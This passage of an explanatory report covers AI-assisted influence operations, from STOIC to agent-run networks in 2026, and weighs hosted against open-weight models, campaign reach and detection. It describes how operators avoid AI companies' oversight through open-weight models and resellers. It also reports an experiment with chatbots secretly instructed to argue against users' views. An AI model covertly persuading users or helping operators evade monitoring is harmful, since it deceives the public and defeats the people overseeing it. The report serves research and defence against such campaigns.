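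Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, called for an investigation in Israel. FakeReporter's chief executive, Achiya Schatz, warned Israelis that "we can find ourselves easily targeted by these kinds of tools". STOIC had already aimed posts about the Histadrut at Israelis, and IntelEye's accounts joined the Israeli election debate two years later.

### A large budget and a small audience

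Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 11 Pages, one Group and 32 Instagram accounts. About 2,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram, about 500 followed its Pages, and fewer than 100 had joined the Group. FakeReporter counted more than 40,000 followers across X, Facebook and Instagram. Most were probably on X, although Meta's figures do not include followers of the personal Facebook accounts. Many may have been bots, since Meta found that the operators had apparently bought likes and followers from Vietnam.

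If the ministry spent the whole reported budget on this network, each of those 40,000 followers, bots included, cost about $50. Real users who replied to the comments often called them propaganda. One of the campaign's YouTube channels had published a single video, which had no views.

OpenAI rated the operation 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. A 2 means the operation was active on several platforms but did not reach real communities. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, said new technology had not solved the operators' old problem of getting people to believe them, Michigan Public reported in *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*.

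### People then, agents now

STOIC advertised its use of AI to "create targeted content and organically distribute it quickly", TechSpot reported, but people still connected the steps. The table compares their work with what US officials and IntelEye have said about the agents of 2026.

| Task | STOIC, 2023–24 | Agent campaigns, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining accounts | Operators used fake and hijacked accounts, and probably bought replacements from account farms | Agents opened accounts; IntelEye says it bought its own |
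| Inventing people | Operators asked a model for biographies to fit a chosen age, gender and place | Agents set up the false identities |
| Writing | A model generated articles and comments at the operators' request | Agents generated posts as part of a longer task |
| Replying | Accounts answered public figures and one another, often off the subject | Agents replied to posts and comments |
| Coordinating | Operators chose the subjects and moved accounts between them | Agents coordinated the messages, within aims that people set |

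The officials described four campaigns together, so the last column may fit some better than others. It is also unclear whether STOIC's staff pasted in each comment by hand or used posting software.

Some automation existed by then. In 2024, a Russian operation that OpenAI called Bad Grammar used OpenAI's models to correct code that was apparently meant to post on Telegram automatically. The operation then generated comments and published them through at least a dozen accounts. Its invented Americans sometimes took opposite sides beneath the same post, so two-sided commenting predates agents. OpenAI thought this might be a way to attract particular audiences or promote division.

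Agents could avoid some of the mistakes that exposed STOIC. Several of its accounts used the same computer-generated face, and sometimes two of them answered the same post. An agent could avoid duplicate replies by checking the conversation first, and it could stay on topic. But agents also make mistakes, and there may be nobody checking what they publish. Even in 2024, Bad Grammar published messages in which OpenAI's model had refused a request.

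### What a hosted model lets its maker do

OpenAI could examine the requests STOIC's staff made, match the resulting comments to public posts and close the accounts behind the requests. OpenAI stopped some of STOIC's activity around the Indian election less than 24 hours after it began.

OpenAI also learned things from the requests that nobody could have found on social media. For example, STOIC had tried to research Israelis who commented publicly on the Histadrut, but the models refused to supply personal information about them. In IntelEye's case, the equivalent records may exist only on the company's own machines.

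A downloaded open-weight model runs without contacting its maker. The maker can stop offering the model or publish a safer version, but the old copies will still run. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the Times that open models allow "a new level of autonomy", according to ChinaTechNews. This autonomy is best understood as the operator's independence from AI companies. An agent can act with just as little human help on a hosted model, but the company hosting the model can stop the agent.

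A downloaded model may still run on another company's machines. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they fill 671 gigabytes, slightly more than eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold. A company with seven employees would probably rent such equipment rather than buy it. The cloud provider could end the contract, but providers do not normally read what their customers' models write and might not act without a complaint. DeepSeek also published much smaller models that run on a single graphics processor, so an operator with modest needs could avoid renting.

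It is unclear from the coverage where IntelEye ran its agents. If it used DeepSeek's own online service, DeepSeek could have seen the requests and cut the company off, as OpenAI did with STOIC.

### How much OpenAI's intervention achieved

The campaign was about seven months old when OpenAI announced its action, and outside researchers had already exposed parts of it. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI claimed only to have "disrupted the activity, not the company". STOIC could have signed up under another name or moved to a different model. A week after the announcement, the Times found the campaign still active on X.

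Customers can also hide behind a reseller. One part of Doppelgänger, the Russian operation, reached OpenAI's models through a service that helped people in Russia get around OpenAI's regional restrictions. OpenAI disabled the service's access, but it first had to discover the service's link to the propaganda.

Safeguards were also only a partial obstacle. OpenAI's models refused to generate cartoons of European politicians for Doppelgänger, but they wrote thousands of words of ordinary political comment for all five operations that OpenAI described. A comment about campus antisemitism is harmless if a real student posts it under her own name, and the request usually doesn't show that a company will post it under a false one.

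The makers of hosted models can therefore help limit misuse, but not reliably. They have the most evidence of it when an operator sends many similar requests, as a network of a thousand agents would have to do every day.

### Who else can intervene

The accounts still have to appear on a platform. Meta's automatic systems had disabled a large share of STOIC's accounts before Meta's investigators started work, and STOIC kept replacing them. Meta then banned STOIC and demanded in a letter that it stop breaking the rules. Meta could do the same to a network built on DeepSeek, because none of these steps depended on which model had written the comments.

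Account sellers are another possible target. STOIC apparently depended on them for replacement accounts, and IntelEye says it bought all its accounts. Police can arrest sellers or seize their equipment if they have broken the law, and platforms can sue them. Growing cooperation against online fraud suggests how this might work across borders. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) describes an operation in which 15 technology companies and police from ten countries acted against scam networks in West Africa. But fraud victims lose money and complain to the police, so governments may put less effort into finding people who sell accounts for political comments.

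States can also seize a campaign's web domains, as the FBI did in 2020 to the International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian propaganda organisation. By 2024 the organisation was publishing on a new domain with help from OpenAI's models, but the seizures and repeated removals had shrunk its online presence, and its TikTok account had ten followers.

If the Times was right that the Israeli government paid STOIC, the government had a reason to leave the company alone, which made it a poor safeguard. Meta and OpenAI did not need the government's permission to act.

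### Hosted models in 2026

Some operators still use hosted models instead of downloaded ones. The Israeli network that Meta removed in August 2026 got its comments through an AI platform's API, which usually means a hosted model. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described Russian and Iranian campaigns that had used ChatGPT. The same month, DiResta wrote that Iranian state propagandists had used Claude, Anthropic's hosted model, to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns.

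Iran was using hosted models in the same year that it reportedly ran agents on a Chinese open-weight model. Users of a hosted model don't need their own equipment or technical staff, and for a propagandist drafting a document, that may outweigh the risk of losing an account. Someone planning to run hundreds of fake accounts for months has a stronger reason to avoid supervision by the model's host.

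Losing access to a model may not end such a campaign. OpenAI could close the Russian operators' accounts, but it could not close the false research centre they had set up. The operation had recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These recruits produced much of the centre's published material themselves, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

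### The case for open-weight models

Many people want open-weight models for the same features that put them beyond their makers' control. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that start-ups could build on such models without depending on one supplier, and that businesses and public bodies could use them on data too sensitive to send to another company. The plan also stressed their value to academic researchers, who often need a model's weights to do rigorous experiments. A scientist can keep a downloaded model and repeat a test years later, while the maker of a hosted model may change or retire it.

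Independence also matters politically, because a company that can cut off a propagandist can do the same to a journalist or to everyone in a country it chooses not to serve. If only a few firms controlled access to capable models, their rules and mistakes would affect people with no alternative.

IntelEye's defence provides another example. OpenAI's rules forbid automated systems that pose as real people, so IntelEye would have needed special permission to run its test on ChatGPT. It needed nobody's approval to study what happens when safeguards are weak with an open-weight model. This is useful for defensive research, but it also meant no AI company was in a position to ask why the test needed a real election.

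The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that open-weight models help research and business, particularly where money is short. It also warned that developers cannot recall these models, that users can remove their safeguards more easily, and that misuse on private machines is harder to trace.

Developers may be able to make some safeguards harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data, and the model then resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing knowledge. This approach would not work well against fake accounts, because a model learns to write convincing political comments from ordinary conversation, and filtering that out would leave a model that few people could use.

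Influence operations give less reason to restrict open-weight models than they first appear to. STOIC operated for months using a hosted model, and restrictions on new releases would not affect the copies that operators already have. Platforms can also remove the accounts whatever model is behind them. The strongest argument for restrictions is the loss of evidence when operators use open-weight models. OpenAI could describe STOIC's plans for Ghana before the campaign started, but information about what IntelEye told its agents to do has to come from IntelEye itself.

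## Reach and detection: a comparison with the Iranian network removed in August 2026

An operator that runs a model on its own machines does not depend on the model's maker, but it still needs an audience. IntelEye had about 1,000 working accounts and, according to Sellek, little success with them. A network run from Iran had only 35 accounts on Facebook and Instagram but about 79,400 followers. Meta announced that it had removed the Iranian network in August 2026, three weeks before the Times article.

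### The Iranian meme accounts

The network had 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. Meta reported that its operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They ran meme accounts about US politics that attacked Republicans and commented on immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. A meme can reach more people than a comment under someone else's post, because people often share jokes without asking who made them.

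The operators also tried to reach other accounts' followers. They tagged journalists and politicians, and messaged prominent political figures and news outlets to propose publishing something together. Instagram shows a joint post to both accounts' followers, so one acceptance could have greatly enlarged the audience. A Meta spokesperson said in Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* that nobody accepted.

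The spokesperson called the network's reach "moderate" and its engagement "meaningful but limited". Axios pointed out that most state-backed campaigns do worse, although the tactics were not especially new. Meta did not publish the number of views or likes, or estimate how many followers were real people in the United States.

### Did AI agents run it?

The Iranian campaign in the Times article closely resembles this network. ChinaTechNews, which reproduced much of the article, described accounts that posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread memes and anti-Republican views. Nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts, which were active in the first half of 2026, the period that Meta's report mainly covers.

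Only one of the three Iranian networks in Meta's report targeted Americans, so it is very probably the one in the Times, though neither Meta nor the news coverage confirms this. The follower count alone would be weak evidence of a match, because Meta also removed an Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan that had about 77,200 Instagram followers.

The Times's sources said that AI agents had generated the accounts, but Meta wrote only that some of the network's content was AI-generated. Elsewhere in its report, Meta gave the Israeli network as its example of automated commenting.

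Both could be accurate. Meta sees what accounts do on its platforms but may not see the software on the operators' machines, and US intelligence agencies may have had other sources. Meta may also have finished its summary before anyone established how the accounts worked. Alternatively, the Times's sources may have exaggerated the role of agents in a campaign that people mostly ran themselves.

One or two people could run 35 accounts by hand, so agents would have saved the operators little work. Even if agents did run the accounts, they may have attracted an audience because of the memes they posted, and a person could have chosen those memes. The network is therefore good evidence that a few fake accounts can attract followers, but it does little to show that agents are better at this than people.

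### Four ways to measure a campaign

The numbers of accounts, followers and reactions measure the size of a network and the response to its posts, although some of the followers may be fake too. None of these figures establishes that the posts changed anyone's opinion. That requires knowing what people thought before and after seeing the posts, and what similar people who never saw them thought.

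| Case | Accounts | Followers | Engagement | Changed opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian network | 35 | About 79,400 on Instagram | "Meaningful but limited"; no figures | No data |
| IntelEye | About 1,000 working | No data | "Not very successful"; no figures | No data |
| Israeli network removed by Meta | 1,259, plus 4 Pages | About 248,000 on Instagram and 32,500 on Pages | No data | No data |
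| STOIC | 542, plus 11 Pages and a Group | More than 40,000 across three platforms | Hostile replies; no totals | No data |

Among the cases in this account, only the Zurich experiment, with its deltas, recorded anything like a change of opinion.

IntelEye's agents worked by posting comments, so views and replies from real users would measure their reach better than follower counts. The platforms should have a record of the replies and may have one of the views.

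### Why more accounts need not mean more reach

Meta's report uses the same counting method for networks of different sizes, so they can be compared. The table covers seven of them. Adding the two follower columns together could count some people twice, because the same person may follow both a Page and an Instagram account.

| Origin and target | Accounts, Pages and Groups | Page followers | Instagram followers |
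|---|---|---|---|
| Israel; eight countries | 1,263 | 32,500 | 248,000 |
| Russia; Moldova, the US, Ukraine and African countries | 144 | 8,000 | 900 |
| Iran; Azerbaijan and its neighbours | 118 | 23,600 | 77,200 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria; ten countries | 88 | None listed | 500 |
| France and Spain; France and African countries | 38 | 184,200 | 5,400 |
| Iran; the US | 35 | None listed | 79,400 |
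| Russia; mainly France | 24 | 200 | 200 |

Each of the three smallest networks had between 24 and 38 accounts, Pages and Groups, but their audiences ranged from a few hundred followers to more than 180,000. Advertising explains some of the difference, since the network based in France and Spain spent about $21,400 on ads. But the Russian network in the last row, which promoted a fake research institute, spent about $6,400 and had almost no followers.

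The Iranian network's Instagram accounts averaged about 2,560 followers each. At that average, IntelEye's accounts would have had more than 2.5 million followers in total, equal to a quarter of Israel's population, but nobody has suggested a following anywhere near that size. An operator can add accounts much faster than it can attract followers.

Two Six Technologies found a similar pattern on X in its study of Russian and Chinese accounts from 2024 to 2026. The typical inauthentic account received one reaction, such as a like or share, for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year, however, about 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post. At those rates, the 15 accounts would attract as many reactions as 765 to 16,500 typical accounts that posted equally often. Some of the reactions came from other inauthentic accounts, so the true advantage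 may be smaller.

In 2026, 72 per cent of the successful accounts' posts contained original material, compared with 10 per cent for inauthentic accounts as a whole. The rest of the network mostly passed that material on.

IntelEye's results could have been as poor as those of the typical account. If each of its 1,000 accounts had posted five comments a day and received reactions at the rates Two Six found, the network would have received between 100 and about 1,700 reactions a day, spread over 5,000 comments. Sellek could reasonably call either figure unsuccessful. But comments under other people's posts may do better or worse than posts on X.

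### What operators have used AI for

The number of accounts Two Six counted stayed roughly level, which is the best evidence against an imminent surge in agent-run accounts. The company suggested that operators might lack the skill to have agents open accounts, or that X's protections might be good enough to prevent it. Operators instead reused old accounts for new campaigns. Among pro-Russian accounts, the share of original posts with images more than quadrupled, and the median number of languages used rose from two to six, probably with the help of AI translation.

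The study covered one platform and two countries' interests, so it could not have counted IntelEye's accounts or the Iranian ones. It also left out throwaway accounts made for a single story and accounts that discussed another country's politics without ever mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine. The study could have missed the Chinese campaign in the Times for that reason. On average, 14 of every 100 accounts that the company's models labelled inauthentic were authentic, and the models missed 17 of every 100 inauthentic accounts.

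DiResta's review for Lawfare in October 2026 gives other examples of propagandists using AI for ordinary office work. Iranian state propagandists used Claude to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce articles. This probably makes a propaganda office more productive, but writing articles faster doesn't guarantee that people will read them.

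### Changing the subject

Some researchers think persuasion is the wrong test. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University studied 11 false stories that the Russian campaign Storm-1516 spread about Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. They explained their method in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026).

Each story contained a word that people had hardly ever used in connection with Zelenskyy, such as "Cartier" in a story about his wife's shopping. The researchers measured what share of the X posts mentioning him also contained that word, before and after the story appeared. In the week after it appeared, a story made up about 8 per cent of all discussion of Zelenskyy on average.

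That is a large share for an invented story. A word count presumably includes people who repeated the story to mock or deny it, so it does not measure belief. Linvill argues that this may not matter, because a politician who sees everyone discussing a scandal may act as though the public believed it.

Storm-1516 succeeded partly by using influencers who already had audiences, and real users then repeated its stories. The Iranian operators tried something similar by asking journalists and politicians to collaborate, but failed. IntelEye's agents joined an argument about Netanyahu that millions of Israelis were already having. There was no unusual word to count, so this method could not separate the agents' contribution from everyone else's without a list of the accounts.

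### Experiments on persuasion

Language models can be persuasive in a direct conversation. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some talked with a model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, while a control group talked with a model about a non-political topic. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. The attempts at persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

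The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. In an election, an agent might therefore be better at getting a party's sympathisers to act than at winning over its opponents. But signing a petition takes only a minute, and the researchers paid participants to stay in the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that the main obstacle outside an experiment may be getting people to engage at all.

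*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment from November 2026 that tested that obstacle directly. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. Some of the chatbots had secret instructions to argue against the voter's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Other voters used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

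| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

Researchers can compare effects measured on different scales by expressing them in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. The hidden campaign had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation, and the one-point change in support was too small to distinguish from chance.

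Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Four in ten people in the hidden campaign never saw basic income mentioned. The instructions raised the share of people who saw at least one argument by 51 percentage points, and dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.07 on those who did. That is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark seems to be much weaker than a sustained argument, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded than the rest.

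The choice of model probably does not explain the weak result. Participants used a mixture of Claude and DeepSeek, the model family IntelEye built its agents on. When Velez and colleagues tested both in single conversations about basic income, DeepSeek moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82.

Neither experiment tested fake accounts. A comment under a politician's post is more like the passing remark than the long conversation, which suggests a small effect. But a reader who takes the commenter for a fellow citizen may be less guarded than someone talking to a chatbot, and hundreds of similar comments may make an opinion look popular. No experiment described here measured the effect of so many comments.

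A small effect can matter if it reaches enough people. One percentage point of the valid votes in Israel's election is about 57,000 votes, slightly more than a Knesset seat requires. A campaign with an average effect of one point would have to reach the entire electorate to gain that many. If it reached 100,000 voters, it would gain about 1,000 votes, or fewer if its accounts argued for both sides.

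### How investigators find networks

Investigators usually identify a network by behaviour that unrelated people would be unlikely to share, such as posting the same material at the same moment, rather than by the wording of one post. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team, did this before Armenia's election in June. Its *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) identified six accounts on X that had each posted nearly identical messages in eight to twelve campaigns. The most active account had published more than 373,000 posts since May 2023, or over 325 a day.

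Technical traces can connect accounts that look unrelated. Viginum, for example, found BlackCore's tools on the same server as one of the company's web pages. Accounts also probably have a common operator if they keep appearing under the same few pages or all began following someone on the same day.

Companies also share evidence with each other. Meta found the Russian network behind the fake research institute after a tip from OpenAI, while Meta's own investigators found the Iranian meme accounts.

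These methods can work no matter how well a model writes. A dormant account publishes no text for a filter to examine, but its connections to other accounts may still expose it. Size is also a disadvantage for the operator, because a thousand accounts that support one another leave more connections to find than a few dozen do.

### Does detection still work?

Every influence network Meta described in August had used generative AI in some form, whether for profile pictures or for entire streams of posts. Meta had found them all through behaviour, technical evidence and links between accounts, and it concluded that this approach remained effective. But it also expected agents to change the contest between influence networks and defenders, and wrote that the defenders' advantage was "likely not indefinite".

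Meta can only count the networks it caught, which weakens this argument. If agents were running other networks that looked entirely human, neither Meta's report nor Two Six's data would include them. Meta also has an interest in telling the public that its defences work.

A fairer test starts with accounts already known to be fake. The NATO centre's purchases provided such accounts, and far more of them disappeared from X than from TikTok. They came from ordinary commercial suppliers, so agents that imitate people well might survive longer.

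Critics expect detection to get worse. *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, argues that repetition made older bot farms easier to detect and that AI has removed much of this advantage. It cites a study in which AI-written election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half of the cases examined. In *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, DiResta said that generated text is harder to identify than generated pictures or video, and that agents now let fake accounts hold a conversation.

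This is strong evidence against relying on the text alone, but Meta says it does not do that. Crichton's point, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, that agents blend in is a more serious challenge to Meta, because an account that both writes and behaves like a person would also weaken some of the behavioural evidence.

Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues developed this argument in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in the journal Science in January 2026. They define a swarm as a group of agents with lasting identities that pursue a shared goal, respond to what people say and adjust their tactics together. They fear that a swarm could join real communities and create a false impression of agreement. A reader who would dismiss one stranger's opinion may give it more weight when dozens of apparently independent people share it.

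The article warns about what the technology makes possible but does not measure a swarm's effect on a real election. The campaigns covered in the Times had some of the features the article describes, since agents reportedly coordinated their messages, but officials still called the campaigns crude and noticed them within months. Earlier detection would be more reassuring, because a campaign aimed at an election may need only a few weeks.

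The accounts in a swarm also have to act together to create an impression of agreement, and investigators can look for that coordination. Schroeder, Kunst and colleagues therefore recommended continuous monitoring for unlikely patterns of coordination and an independent body to collect evidence of AI-run campaigns.

Such a body would need data that outsiders are finding harder to obtain. The *Annual Report* (2026) of Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) describes growing barriers to access. Linvill and Warren got around the problem on X by mostly using post counts, which were enough to follow a story about Cartier. But finding an unknown network usually requires the posts themselves, their times and the accounts behind them. Meta publishes technical indicators from the networks it removes, which other researchers can use to check those cases but not to work out how many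 networks Meta has missed.
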